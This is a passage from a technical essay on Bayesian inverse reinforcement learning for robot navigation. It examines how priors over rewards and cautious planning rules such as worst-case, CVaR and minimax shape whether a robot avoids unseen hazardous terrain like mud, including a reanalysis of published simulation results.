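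The cautious designer can accept this if mistakes in one direction are much worse than mistakes in the other. If the short route had harmless brick instead of mud, the robot would lose 0.6 in reward by taking the detour. Driving into the worst possible mud would lose it 2.4 more than the detour, and a robot that sinks may lose far more. A designer who knows nothing about either terrain might reasonably accept the 0.6 loss every time.

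Cautious planning needs a familiar alternative that is not much worse. Lavaland usually provided one, since lava covered only 5% of the test map. Where most things are new, the robot may have no acceptable route. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving entirely when the penalty was high enough. A village robot can stand still while it asks someone for help, but Brown and colleagues warn that an overcautious car might never merge onto a busy highway.

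Even where the robot can keep moving, it may never choose the best plan. In the 2026 gridworlds, the truly optimal policy scored −4.1 over the worst 10% of the near-exact posterior, compared with 62.1 for the cautious policy. The optimal policy went through cells the learner knew little about, many of which were fine.

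## The case that no prior over rewards is neutral

A cautious designer still has to choose a broad prior, usually a uniform one that spreads probability evenly over the possible rewards. But this can make some behaviours much more likely than others before the robot has seen any demonstrations.

Suppose a driver comes to a junction. A left turn leads to a street with reward x. The right turn itself earns nothing but leads to a fork, where the driver picks between streets with rewards y and z. Each reward has a uniform prior from −1 to 1, so the possible combinations fill a cube with a volume of 8. A policy specifies one action at the junction and one at the fork, so there are four policies.

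| Policy | Optimal when | Volume | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left at the junction, y at the fork | x ≥ y ≥ z | 4/3 | 1/6 |
| Left at the junction, z at the fork | x ≥ z ≥ y | 4/3 | 1/6 |
| Right at the junction, y at the fork | y ≥ x and y ≥ z | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| Right at the junction, z at the fork | z ≥ x and z ≥ y | 8/3 | 1/3 |

The robot has no information about the streets, yet it assigns probability 2/3 to a right turn because two of the three streets are on the right.

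### Uneven probabilities for policies

Lazzati and Metelli prove that a uniform prior over rewards can favour some policies in this way. Their Proposition 3.1 covers demonstrators who always act optimally. The proof uses a problem of the same shape as the junction, with four rewards and four policies. One policy is optimal for rewards that fill 8/3 of a total volume of 16, so its probability is 1/6 instead of 1/4. They conclude that the uniform prior encodes knowledge the designer doesn't have.

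The imbalance can be total when rewards belong to places, as in the village. Suppose there are two parking spaces, and at each step the robot can stay where it is or drive to the other. Driving back and forth forever is optimal only if the two spaces have exactly the same reward. This has probability zero under a uniform prior and under any other prior with a density over the two rewards, so choosing a different density would not restore the balance.

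Proposition 3.2 extends the result to noisy demonstrators. For example, when a driver chooses between two roads, with β = 1 and both rewards between −1 and 1, the first road's reward minus the second's equals the log odds of choosing the first road. The larger the difference in either direction, the fewer pairs of rewards produce it. The pairs that lead a driver to choose each road half the time form a line of length 2, measured along one of the rewards. For a driver who takes the first road a third of the time, the length is 2 − log 2, or about 1.31. Because the difference cannot exceed 2, this prior rules out a driver who takes the same road more than 88% of the time.

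For optimal demonstrators, the imbalance comes from the particular map. Lazzati and Metelli show that if the map's transition probabilities are uniformly random, the uniform prior gives every deterministic policy the same probability on average. But a robot that knows its map cannot rely on that average, and the result does not hold for noisy demonstrators.

Unequal probabilities can be reasonable. A right turn at the junction leaves more options open, so a driver with unknown tastes may well be more likely to take it. If the four policies were equally likely, the driver would end up in the left street with probability 1/2 and in each of the others with probability 1/4, because two of the policies lead to the left street and only one leads to each of the others. No prior can make both the policies and the streets equally likely, so the designer has to choose between them.

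### The range and the list of features

The mean penalty that a uniform prior gives unseen mud depends on the prior's limits and on the scale on which it is uniform. Suppose a neutral cell has a penalty of 1 and a designer knows only that a mud cell's penalty is between 1 and 100. A uniform prior on the penalty has a mean of 50.5. A uniform prior on the logarithm of the penalty, which treats 1 to 10 as just as likely as 10 to 100, gives a mean penalty of 21.5. An expected-reward planner would cross up to 50 neutral cells to avoid one mud cell under the first prior, and up to 21 under the second.

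A designer's choice of features can determine whether demonstrations involving grass change the robot's estimate of the reward for mud. When grass and mud had separate features with uniform priors from −1 to 1, the driver's five choices of asphalt over grass left the mean for mud at 0. Another designer might use a "soft ground" feature, active on both grass and mud, and a "muddy" feature, active only on mud. The reward for a mud cell is then the sum of the two weights. If both weights also have uniform priors from −1 to 1, the five choices lower the mean of the soft-ground weight to −0.56, which lowers the expected reward of mud to −0.56 as well.

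Both designers could call their priors uninformative, but the second has built in the kind of relation between terrains that would be explicit in an informed prior.

### Best, average and worst cases

More data would not remove the need for such choices. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises the ambiguity that remains with unlimited data from several sources, including demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories. A robot has to act despite this ambiguity, and Lazzati and Metelli divide existing methods into three groups by how they handle it. All three start from the feasible set, which contains the rewards that fit the demonstrator's policy, and measure a plan by how far it falls short of the best plan under a given reward.

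| Approach | What the robot minimises | What the designer must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Best-case | Shortfall under one reward from the set | Which reward |
| Average-case | Average shortfall over the set | How to weight the rewards |
| Worst-case | Largest shortfall over the set | Limits on the set |

Maximum entropy IRL and Choi and Kim's MAP method are best-case methods in this scheme, because they work well if the reward they pick is the true one. Ramachandran and Amir's expected-reward planning is an average-case method. Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging because they consider best-case methods too optimistic and think worst-case methods can be too conservative. When they drew one feasible reward at random and planned with it in a new gridworld, the resulting behaviour had little in common with the expert's.

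Worst-case planning needs limits on what mud could be worth. Without them, driving through mud could lose any amount and going around it could forgo any amount, so every plan would have an infinite worst case. Even with limits, a worst-case method that counts missed opportunities as losses may not avoid mud. Suppose one cell of mud is worth between −1 and 1 and the detour costs 0.1. Compared with the detour, crossing can lose at most 0.9. Compared with crossing, the detour can lose up to 1.1, if the mud turns out to be good. If the robot has to commit to one route, it will cross. The cautious planners that kept the robot out of mud compared plans with a familiar standard, so they did not count a missed opportunity as a loss.

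### A prior that treats policies equally

To remove the bias from averaging, Lazzati and Metelli replace the limits on rewards with limits on two other quantities. The value V(s) is the total discounted reward the demonstrator can expect from state s under the best policy. The advantage A(s, a) is the amount by which action a falls short of the best action there, so it is zero for the best action and negative for the others. For an optimal demonstrator, the two determine the reward:

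r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] + A(s, a)

Their prior is uniform over all rewards for which V and A stay within set bounds. They adjust the bound on V for each policy to cancel how much this formula stretches or shrinks volumes. Sampling from the prior then amounts to picking a deterministic policy uniformly at random, a random value for each state, and a random shortfall for each action the policy doesn't take.

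For noisy demonstrators, they prove that all policies whose action probabilities stay above a minimum have feasible sets of the same volume. The prior is still not uniform over behaviour in every sense. In the choice between two roads, it is uniform over the logarithm of the odds. If the bounds allow probabilities down to one in a million, the cut-off in their simulations, the robot starts out 84% sure that the driver takes one road or the other more than 90% of the time. With a prior uniform over the probability itself, it would be 20% sure.

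The average reward over the feasible set has a simple formula under each model of the demonstrator. Here π(a | s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s. The rewards are rescaled, which doesn't change the best policy.

| Demonstrator | Reward in a visited state | Reward in an unvisited state |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for the demonstrated action, 0 for others | 1 / number of actions |
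| Maximum entropy | log π(a \| s) | Log of the cut-off |
| Noisy choice by Q\* | log of π(a \| s) divided by the highest π in s | Log of the cut-off |

In the optimal case, these numbers come from the shortfalls alone, because the random values average to zero. In units of the average shortfall, the demonstrated action has a mean of 0 and a rejected action has a mean of −1. In an unvisited state, each of the A actions is the best one with probability 1/A, so its mean is −(1 − 1/A). Adding 1 to each mean gives the table's first row.

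Lazzati and Metelli also consider priors that make some policies more likely than others. An action's reward in an unvisited state is then the prior probability that the expert would have taken it there. (The formula printed in their appendix has the probability that the expert would not have taken it, which contradicts the 1/A result when there are more than two actions.)

### What the robot does on unfamiliar ground

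With five actions, an optimal-demonstrator robot earns 0.2 for each step on unfamiliar ground, compared with 1 for repeating the expert's action in a familiar place and 0 for doing anything else there. Moving three cells against the expert's direction of travel earns it nothing, while crossing three unfamiliar cells earns it 0.6, so it takes the unfamiliar route, whether that is brick or mud.

The robots that assume noisy demonstrators do the opposite. The theorems behind them cover only the case in which the expert visits every state, so the algorithms set the rewards for unvisited states. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the algorithms replace any very small probability with a cut-off, and they give unvisited states the lowest reward the cut-off allows. With a cut-off of one in a million, that reward is about −13.8 per step. Under the maximum entropy model, a familiar action that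 the expert took 10% of the time has a reward of −2.3, so the robot would take about six such steps to avoid one step in an unvisited state. With a cut-off of one in a hundred, it would take only two, so the robot's caution depends on the choice of cut-off.

None of the three methods could guide the robot through the new part of the village. They attach rewards to states and actions, not to terrain, so every unvisited cell there would earn the same reward. Mud, grass and asphalt would all earn 0.2 per step, or all earn −13.8.

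### Whether the balance survives in a new environment

The prior also depends on the training map. If the council made a street one-way, the robot would start with different beliefs about what drivers want, even though their tastes hadn't changed. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that this looks odd, but reply that they don't assume the expert's reward came from the prior. They use the prior only as a mathematical tool for weighting the alternatives.

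But the robot needs the prior for its new environment, where the balance can fail. In the paper's counterexample, two actions keep the agent in the same state during training, but one of them leads to a second state in the new environment. The paper's calculation sets the bound on advantages to twice the bound on values, which gives one policy a 1/3 probability of being optimal in the new environment and the other 2/3, the same imbalance as at the junction.

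Their simulations use 10-by-10 grids in which the agent can move in four directions or stay put. In the new grid, each movement action takes the agent in the opposite direction, but the agent still tends to repeat the expert's actions. If it starts outside the area the expert visited, it heads there first. This happens because every state's value averages to zero, so the agent learns which actions the expert preferred but not which places the expert was trying to reach. The paper proves that if the expert visited every state and there are no added constraints, the optimal and noisy-choice models carry the expert's best actions over unchanged to any new environment, even one where those actions have different effects.

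That removes much of the reason for learning a reward instead of copying actions. The simulations don't measure harm either. Some of the new grids contain forbidden cells, but the researchers marked those by hand, and the agent avoids them because of a constraint on its planner.

### Doing without a prior

Another response is to keep the whole feasible set and add information that shrinks it. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines such a set for an expert whose shortfall from optimal behaviour lies within a known range. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit ε on how far short of optimal they fall. The method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit, and it uses no prior and no model of how people make mistakes.

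In one test, a 20-by-20 grid had 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward. This gap fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. For maximum entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fitted a reward to the demonstrators' combined habits, including their mistakes.

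The designer still makes several choices. The limits on shortfall are prior knowledge about the demonstrators, and Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them when they are unknown. The researchers also require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to one. The set still includes a reward that is the same everywhere, so they select the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy, such as acting at random.

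They also offer an optional margin δ against any combination of state and action that no demonstrator visited. If a policy spends a share m of its discounted time on such combinations, its shortfall under the learned reward is at least

δm − ε_min

where ε_min is the smallest declared limit. With δ = 0.2 and ε_min = 0.05, a policy that spent half its time on unvisited combinations would fall at least 0.05 short of the best one. With δ = 0, the formula gives no such guarantee. The demonstrations cannot determine δ, so the designer has to decide how strongly to count unfamiliarity against a route.

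## A robot trained with a uniform and a Dirichlet prior on the same demonstrations

Ellis and colleagues trained the village robot on one set of recordings, first with a uniform prior and then with a Dirichlet prior, and compared the results. They kept the likelihood and the planning rule the same, so any difference between the two robots comes from the prior. A third robot used maximum entropy IRL.

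### From recordings to a cost map

With three terrains and possible weights of −2, −1, 0 and 1, there are only 64 weight vectors, so a program can compute the posterior probability of each one directly. With ten terrains, there would be more than a million.

The uniform prior covers the 60 vectors whose weights aren't all equal, and the Dirichlet prior works through the softmax function.

The researchers set β, the robot's confidence in the driver, to a low value of 0.3. At that value, a driver with weights of 1 for asphalt and −2 for grass would choose one cell of asphalt over one cell of grass only 71% of the time. But the evidence accumulates over a route. Given a choice between ten cells of asphalt and ten of grass, the same driver would take the grass about once in 8,000 trips.

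The robot then needs one number per terrain for its planner. For each terrain i, it adds up the posterior probabilities of the vectors that share a given weight, which produces a probability for each of the four values, and calculates the normalised entropy:

Hᵢ = −Σ_k P(wᵢ = k | D) log P(wᵢ = k | D) / log 4

This is 1 if all four values are equally likely and 0 if the robot is certain of one. The rule for choosing the weight is

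- the lowest weight, −2, if Hᵢ ≥ 1 − ε
- the posterior mean otherwise

where ε is a small number the designer picks. The planner uses a map of costs based on these weights.

Under this rule, the robot uses each terrain's entropy to choose between the two ways of planning described earlier, so no one has to tell it which terrain is new. If the demonstrations contain enough evidence about grass, the entropy for grass falls and the robot uses the mean. The entropy for mud should stay near 1, so the robot should assume the worst about it.

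### Three scenarios with mud

The researchers tested the robots in three simulated scenarios that included mud, with five runs in each. The table shows how much mud the robots drove through, on a scale where 0 means none.

| Scenario | Uniform prior | Dirichlet prior | Maximum entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.209 | 0.062 | 0.312 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0.172 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0.899 |

In the first scenario, the uniform prior reduced mud exposure by a third compared with maximum entropy IRL, and the Dirichlet prior reduced it by four fifths. In the other two scenarios, both Bayesian robots stayed out of the mud.

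Ellis and colleagues conclude that their method can keep a robot off dangerous terrain completely in two of the three scenarios, and lowers its risk in all three, without extra demonstrations. This holds for both the uniform and the Dirichlet prior. On these results, a robot does not need an informed prior to do better than maximum entropy IRL, although the informed prior helped in the scenario where the two priors' results differed.

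Maximum entropy IRL performs poorly because it assigns mud a weight of 0, between those of asphalt (0.567) and grass (−0.304). This gives the robot an incentive to enter the mud whenever the asphalt runs out or takes too long.

### The cautious rule never applied to mud

The published entropies show that the Bayesian robots' success did not come from the rule of assuming the worst about unfamiliar terrain. Ellis and colleagues used ε = 0.01, so the entropy of a weight had to reach 0.99 before the robot would assume the worst.

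| Prior | Entropy of the mud weight | Threshold | Weight the robot used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.981 | 0.99 | Posterior mean, −0.687 |
| Dirichlet | 0.797 | 0.99 | Posterior mean |

Both robots planned with the mean mud weight, as an expected-reward planner would. The experiment therefore compares the mean weights the two priors give to unseen mud, and doesn't test the cautious rule.

The Dirichlet prior was likely to keep the rule from applying, because an informed prior is meant to make some weights more probable than others. In the earlier Dirichlet example, where the mean mud weight was −1.12, the entropy is 0.87. The published entropy is lower, at 0.797, so the robot's actual belief was even more concentrated.

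The uniform prior's figures are harder to explain. Before the demonstrations, the mean was −0.5 and the entropy was exactly 1. The demonstrations contained no mud, yet the mean fell to −0.687 and the entropy to 0.981.

### Where the −0.687 came from

The four excluded vectors can account for both changes. The calculation below is reconstructed from the published weights and entropies, and Ellis and colleagues do not give it.

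Suppose the robot concludes from the recordings that asphalt has a weight of 1. The only excluded vector consistent with this is (1, 1, 1), in which grass and mud also have a weight of 1. If grass has a weight of 1, mud can therefore only have a weight of −2, −1 or 0. Otherwise, mud can have any of the four weights.

Now take the likelihood of each grass weight and scale the four likelihoods so that they sum to one. Let p be the share that belongs to a grass weight of 1. Since the recordings contain no evidence about mud, each allowed mud value gets the same probability for a given grass weight. The three mud values allowed with a grass weight of 1 contribute 3p in total, and the four values allowed with the other grass weights contribute 4(1 − p). The sum is 4 − p, so

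P(mud = −2) = P(mud = −1) = P(mud = 0) = 1 / (4 − p)

P(mud = 1) = (1 − p) / (4 − p)

and the mean mud weight is

(−2 − p) / (4 − p)

With p = 0.443, the mean is −0.687 and the normalised entropy is 0.981, as published. The robot assigns 28% probability to each of −2, −1 and 0, and 16% to 1.

Matching two published figures with one adjustable number is good evidence for this explanation, but it isn't proof. The assumption about asphalt is strong. The weights (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2) differ only by a constant, so recordings can distinguish them only if the routes available to the driver differ in length.

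The value of p, 0.443, is also surprising. It would be 0.25 if the recordings contained no evidence about grass, and demonstrations from a driver who avoids grass should lower it. Instead, the recordings raised the probability that grass is as good as asphalt, even though maximum entropy IRL learned a negative grass weight from the same driving. This may be partly because the driver crossed a little grass, and route lengths may also have contributed.

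### How the grid and the exclusion affected the result

If the reconstruction is right, the robot's preference against mud came from two decisions about the grid. The next table shows the mean mud weight for other grids, with p still at 0.443 and asphalt certain to have the highest available weight.

| Possible weights | Equal vectors excluded | All vectors included |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 0, 1 | −0.69 | −0.50 |
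| −1, 0, 1 | −0.17 | 0 |
| −1, 0, 1, 2 | +0.31 | +0.50 |

Most of the negative weight comes from the grid's extra negative value. A designer who used −1, 0 and 1 could just as fairly call the prior uniform, but the robot would then have been nearly indifferent to mud.

The exclusion accounts for the rest. The more likely it is that grass is as good as asphalt, the less likely it is that mud is too. The mean mud weight would be close to −0.5 if the driver had shown clearly that grass was worse than asphalt (p close to 0), and close to −1 if the driver had shown that grass was just as good (p close to 1). This robot would therefore rate mud lower after watching someone drive freely over grass, whereas a designer who thought of both as soft ground would expect it to rate mud higher.

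Leaving out the equal vectors also disabled the cautious rule. With all 64 vectors included, the four mud values would have been exactly equally likely after the recordings, so the entropy would have been 1. The robot would then have given mud a weight of −2 for any ε.

Clearer evidence against grass would have had the same effect. With the vectors excluded, the entropy of the mud weight is above 0.99 whenever p is below about 0.34. So the robot did not meet its threshold partly because it was unsure about grass, a terrain the driver could choose or avoid.

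### How much detour a mean is worth

A mean weight of −0.687 makes mud unattractive to the robot but doesn't rule it out. How far the robot will drive to avoid mud depends on how the program turns weights into costs. Suppose the cost of a cell is 2 minus its weight.

| Source of the mud weight | Cost of an asphalt cell | Cost of a mud cell | Asphalt cells that cost as much as one mud cell |
|---|---|---|---|
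| Maximum entropy IRL, 0 | 1.43 | 2.00 | 1.4 |
| Uniform prior, −0.687 | 1 | 2.69 | 2.7 |
| Example Dirichlet prior, −1.12 | 1 | 3.12 | 3.1 |
| Cautious rule, −2 | 1 | 4.00 | 4.0 |

If a shortcut replaces three cells of asphalt with one of mud, the first two robots will take it and the last two won't. If it replaces two cells of asphalt, only the maximum entropy robot will take it.

This could explain the pattern in the driving results. In two of the scenarios, any clearly negative mud weight may have been enough to make the robot go around. In the first scenario, the detour may have been so long that only the more negative mean was enough. The exact costs are invented, but any planner that trades distance against terrain will have a similar range in which −0.687 is not negative enough.

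### The choice of ε

Ellis and colleagues also report the weights for ε = 0.05, which lowers the threshold to 0.95. The robot with the uniform prior then gives mud the worst-case weight of −2, but it gives grass the same weight because the recordings hadn't reduced its uncertainty about grass enough to bring the entropy below 0.95.

Such a robot would make long detours on asphalt to avoid both grass and mud. Where it has to leave the asphalt, it can no longer use anything it learned about grass. It would cross three cells of mud to avoid four of grass, because the mud route has a total reward of −6 and the grass route −8.

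A value of ε between the two might have worked better. In the reconstruction, grass has a 37% chance of being worth 1, so its entropy can be at most 0.973, while the entropy of mud is 0.981. With ε = 0.02, the robot would have given mud the worst weight and grass its mean. But with any ε below 0.019, it would have given mud its mean too, and with ε = 0.05, it treated both terrains as unknown. A designer would have to find this narrow range again for each new set of recordings.

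The robot with the Dirichlet prior would not have assumed the worst about mud at either setting, because its entropy of 0.797 reaches the threshold only if ε is at least 0.203. Not assuming the worst does no harm when the prior correctly makes mud unattractive. But entropy depends only on how evenly the probability is spread, not on which weights are probable. If the prior had concentrated probability just as strongly on weights that make mud attractive, the entropy would have been the same and the robot would have used the favourable mean.

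The robot can also miss a serious risk under this rule. Suppose it thinks mud's weight is equally likely to be −2 or 1 and has ruled out the values in between. The normalised entropy is only 0.5, so the robot uses the mean of −0.5, despite an even chance that mud has the worst possible weight. A planner based on conditional value at risk (CVaR) would use −2 at any confidence level of 0.5 or more.

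CVaR also requires choosing a level, though. *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (2023) trained a neural network to predict a distribution of costs for each part of an all-terrain vehicle's map. Changing the CVaR level changed how the vehicle treated uncertain terrain such as tall grass. The researchers describe choosing the right level as an open problem, since it seems to depend on speed, surroundings and what the operator wants.

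### How much the comparison can support

The two priors produced different driving in only one scenario, with five runs per prior, and Ellis and colleagues report no statistical test of that difference. Five runs could be enough to establish it, since a standard rank test would give a p-value of 0.008 if every run with the Dirichlet prior drove over less mud than every run with the uniform prior. The averages of 0.062 and 0.209 don't show whether the two sets of runs overlapped.

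The zeros are also less conclusive than they look, because a robot that entered the mud on 45% of its trips would still have about a 5% chance of avoiding it five times in a row.

The larger problem is that all the runs with a given prior use weights learned from one set of recordings, and more runs would not change that. The runs show how consistently the robot drives with those weights, but not what would happen with another driver or with recordings that gave a different p. In the reconstruction, a moderately lower p would have moved the mud weight from −0.687 to −2 in a single step.

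Without the α values, we also don't know how much knowledge the designers put into the Dirichlet prior. They may have expressed only a mild expectation that asphalt is better than other terrain, or made a bad weight for mud almost certain. The first would be much more impressive, because a designer could plausibly supply that knowledge without foreseeing the hazard.

Finally, the experiment took place in simulation, and the robot had perfect terrain labels. If a camera mistakes a patch of mud for asphalt, the robot gives it the asphalt weight under either prior.

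### Rules in place of priors

Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023) later supplied prior knowledge in a different way. In *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, they gave the robot a rule about what to avoid, written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. They tested it with a simulated robot in a village with road, grass and gravel. The rule required a probability of at least 0.9 that the robot would not drive on gravel before reaching its goal.

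An expert recorded ten demonstrations. The researchers scored the learned behaviour with weights of 0.2 for road, −2 for grass and −30 for gravel, although the expert had often driven over gravel. The robot failed to avoid gravel when it learned from the demonstrations alone, but avoided it when it also used the rule.

The demonstrations in this test were misleading, which is a different problem from having no evidence. A Bayesian learner that trusted them could conclude that gravel was acceptable, even if it started with an informed prior against it. A rule restricts the robot no matter how often the expert breaks it. It would also cover mud that never appeared in training, provided the rule named mud and the robot could recognise it.

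The setup also relaxed the assumption of perfect perception. The robot could see only four cells in any direction, and its sensors identified terrain correctly 90% of the time. In a separate maze test, the learner again saw less of its surroundings than the expert had. This reduced its reward by 57% when it had no rule and no memory of past observations, but by almost nothing when it had a rule against entering the bad cells.

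### Terrain without labels

Christian Ellis's 2024 dissertation, *Terrain Aware Autonomous Ground Navigation in Unstructured Environments Informed by Human Demonstrations* (listed on his Oden Institute profile), returns to the Bayesian method. To address the missing labels, it outlines a system that learns to recognise terrain from unlabelled images and human driving, then learns risk-averse weights for what it recognises. In principle, an engineer could deploy the robot in an unfamiliar place without first listing the terrains.

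*Temporally Consistent Unsupervised Segmentation for Mobile Robot Perception* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2025) developed the recognition part further. Its program divides each video frame into small regions, describes each one with an existing vision model, and groups similar regions across the whole video. On RUGD, a standard set of off-road videos, 82% of pixels were correct when each group had to keep the same label throughout a video. The best result from an earlier method, adapted for the same task, was 64%.

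The program mislabeled nearly one pixel in five, whereas the 2021 experiment used perfect labels, and the 2025 tests measured segmentation, not driving. The program also sorted terrain into 50 groups. A grid with four possible weights for each group would have 4⁵⁰ vectors, about 10³⁰, which is too many for the exact calculation that worked for three terrains. The designer would also have to set a prior for groups that have no names.

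### Tests on real vehicles

Some later hardware tests address uncertainty about how a robot moves rather than about reward weights. In *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time* (2025), Ward, Etter and colleagues, including Ellis, let a robot update its model of its own motion after a few seconds of driving on a new surface. They tested this on a small wheeled robot, including at an ice rink, and found that the updates improved planning and reduced collisions. The robot has to drive onto ice to learn how ice affects its motion, and it doesn't learn whether people would have wanted it there.

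*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) also learns costs from demonstrations, but for real off-road vehicles. It uses maximum entropy IRL to train a neural network that predicts a distribution of costs for every cell of the map. The network bases its predictions on the shape and appearance of the ground, so it can assign a cost to terrain that no one drove on in training. That cost depends on how the network generalises from similar-looking ground, whereas the mud weight in the village stayed at its starting value.

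The system also fills in parts of the map that the sensors can't see. In hardware tests, this feature and an adjustment for risk together led to 80% fewer navigation errors and 5% faster driving. The study doesn't compare priors over rewards.

One assumption in its training works much like a cautious prior. The network learns a maximum safe speed for each cell from how fast the expert drove there. Triest and colleagues add a small number of cells the expert never crossed and set their target speed to zero. Some of those cells may contain hazards the expert avoided, but others may be good ground the expert had no reason to visit.

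## Whether the prior or the planning rule prevents the harm

In the village simulation, the priors alone kept the robots out of the mud, because the cautious rule never applied to it. A designer could instead keep a broad prior and use a rule that does apply. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 10 steps by crossing two cells of unseen mud, or in 16 steps by going around. Each step costs 1, and each mud cell adds its weight w. The short path has a total reward of −10 + 2w and the detour −16, so the detour is better if

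−10 + 2w < −16, or w < −3

The planner needs a working value for w. It can use the mean, the worst case, or the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average of the worst fifth of values.

| Prior for w | Mean | Average of worst fifth | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, −10 to 10 | 0, crosses | −8, detours | −10, detours |
| Uniform, −10 to 0 | −5, detours | −9, detours | −10, detours |
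| Uniform, −2 to 2 | 0, crosses | −1.6, crosses | −2, crosses |
| Gaussian, mean −5, standard deviation 1 | −5, detours | −6.4, detours | No lower limit, detours |

The planning rule changes the route only under the uniform prior from −10 to 10. With the range −2 to 2, even worst-case planning sends the robot through the mud, because the prior excludes any weight low enough to justify the detour. If the true weight of mud is −10, the robot gets a reward of −30. With the Gaussian prior, the designer already expects mud to be bad, so the robot goes around it even without cautious planning.

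### Changing the rule but not the belief

Javed and colleagues tested the effect of a cautious planning rule while keeping the posterior the same. A simulated robot arm learned to reach a target from comparisons between demonstrations, none of which entered one region of the table. In the tests, that region sometimes lay between the arm and the target. The posterior for the region's reward weight ranged from −1 to 1.

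A planner that used the mean reward spent an average of 13.5 of its 200 steps in the region. One that put most weight on CVaR spent an average of 1.7 steps there and stayed on the target slightly longer (102 steps against 94.5). Results varied a lot between episodes, and there were only three training runs per method, but the difference is in the direction expected from the table.

The mean weight for the region was positive, although the demonstrations contained no evidence about it. The positive mean may have been due to sampling error, but the expected-reward planner acted on it.

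Accurate knowledge of a hazard doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid it either. In another test, the robot's prior gave a grey patch possible values of −500, −40, 0, 40 and 50, with probabilities of 5%, 5%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The mean is +5, so a planner that maximizes expected reward crosses the patch, even though the worst fifth of outcomes averages −135. If −500 measures the harm correctly, crossing is better on average. A designer who still objects to a 5% chance of catastrophe is objecting to planning by averages, and more knowledge about the patch wouldn't resolve that objection.

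### Putting the caution into the prior

A designer can often get the same route by changing either the planning rule or the prior. In the unknown-tile example from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lowering the tile's mean reward by a little over 3.5 would have kept the planner off the shortcut, just as subtracting two standard deviations did.

Decision theory has a general version of this. A policy is minimax if no other policy has a better worst case. A prior is least favourable if the best policy for it does no better, on average, than the best policy for any other prior. Under certain conditions, a minimax policy is the best policy on average for a least favourable prior.

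A policy's average reward over a prior can't be lower than its worst-case reward, so the best achievable average under any prior is at least as high as the best achievable worst-case reward. The theorem shows that the two are equal for some prior.

In the detour example, let w lie between −10 and 10 and let m be the prior mean. The best achievable average is the larger of −10 + 2m and −16. It is lowest, at −16, whenever m is −3 or lower, so every such prior is least favourable. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, notes that the least favourable prior is also not unique in the problem of estimating an unknown probability. In the detour example, the uniform prior from −10 to 0 is least favourable because its mean is −5. A designer who picks it because mud is usually bad therefore gets the same route as one who allows the full range from −10 to 10 and plans for the worst.

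The conditions are fairly mild. Kempthorne (2016), in *Minimax Procedures*, gives von Neumann's theorem for finitely many possible parameters and decision procedures. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version for finitely many environments with finitely many states and actions, a fixed time limit, and policies that may choose actions at random. Their environments differ in dynamics, but the proof only requires the expected total reward to be an average over the prior and the policy's random choices, which is also true when the environments differ in their rewards. For continuous ranges of weights, *Bayesimax Theory* (2025) assumes compactness and semicontinuity, which roughly mean that the ranges include their end points and the expected loss has no jumps in the wrong direction.

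CVaR also corresponds to a change of prior. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) describes it as the expected reward after an adversary has reweighted the probabilities. For the worst fifth, the adversary may multiply any probability by at most five. A uniform prior from −10 to 10 has a density of 1/20, so the adversary can raise the density to 1/4 between −10 and −6 and set it to zero elsewhere, which gives a mean of −8, as in the table.

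### When the prior doesn't settle the route

A least favourable prior can make the robot's two routes tie. If mud has a 65% chance of being worth −10 and a 35% chance of being worth 10, its mean is −3, and both routes average −16. An expected-reward planner might break the tie by crossing, which has a worst case of −30.

Kempthorne gives a test for detecting this. A policy is minimax if it is the best on average for a prior that puts all its probability on that policy's worst cases. The detour passes because it earns −16 at every mud weight, so every weight is a worst case for it, but crossing fails because a mud weight of 10 is its best case.

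Sometimes no single route is minimax. Suppose the robot wants to minimise its largest shortfall from the route that would have been best in hindsight. Crossing can fall short by 14, if mud is worth −10, and the detour by 26, if mud is worth 10. A robot that can toss a weighted coin does best by crossing 65% of the time, which limits its expected shortfall to 9.1 in both cases:

0.65 × 14 = 0.35 × 26 = 9.1

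The prior with the 65% chance is least favourable here too, and under it both routes have an average shortfall of 9.1. But a planner that always takes the same route could fall short by 14 or 26, depending on the route. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that, as here, the best policy for the least favourable prior may not be minimax, and the robot may need to mix several policies.

For any fixed prior, an expected-reward planner gains nothing by randomising, but cautious planners sometimes randomise. In the factory task, the most cautious policy that Brown and colleagues computed replaced the parts of middle-aged machines only some of the time. That may be sensible for a factory with many machines, but few designers would accept a random choice that will probably send a single robot into mud where it could sink.

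### Finding a least favourable prior

With more than a few routes, a program has to search for such a prior. *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions* (Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues, 2019), a workshop paper, treats the search as a game between the agent and an opponent who chooses the prior. In each round, the agent trains against the average of the opponent's past priors, and the opponent then picks the prior that is worst for the average of the agent's past policies. The average prior converges to a least favourable one. The program then trains a final policy for that prior, though ties can still make this last step fail.

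Their example is a 21-armed bandit, a single choice among arms numbered 0 to 20. The goal is either arm 0 or one of arms 11 to 20, and the reward is minus the squared distance between the chosen arm and the goal.

| Choice | Average under a uniform prior | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 14 | −27.4 | −196 |
| Arm 10 | −44.1 | −100 |

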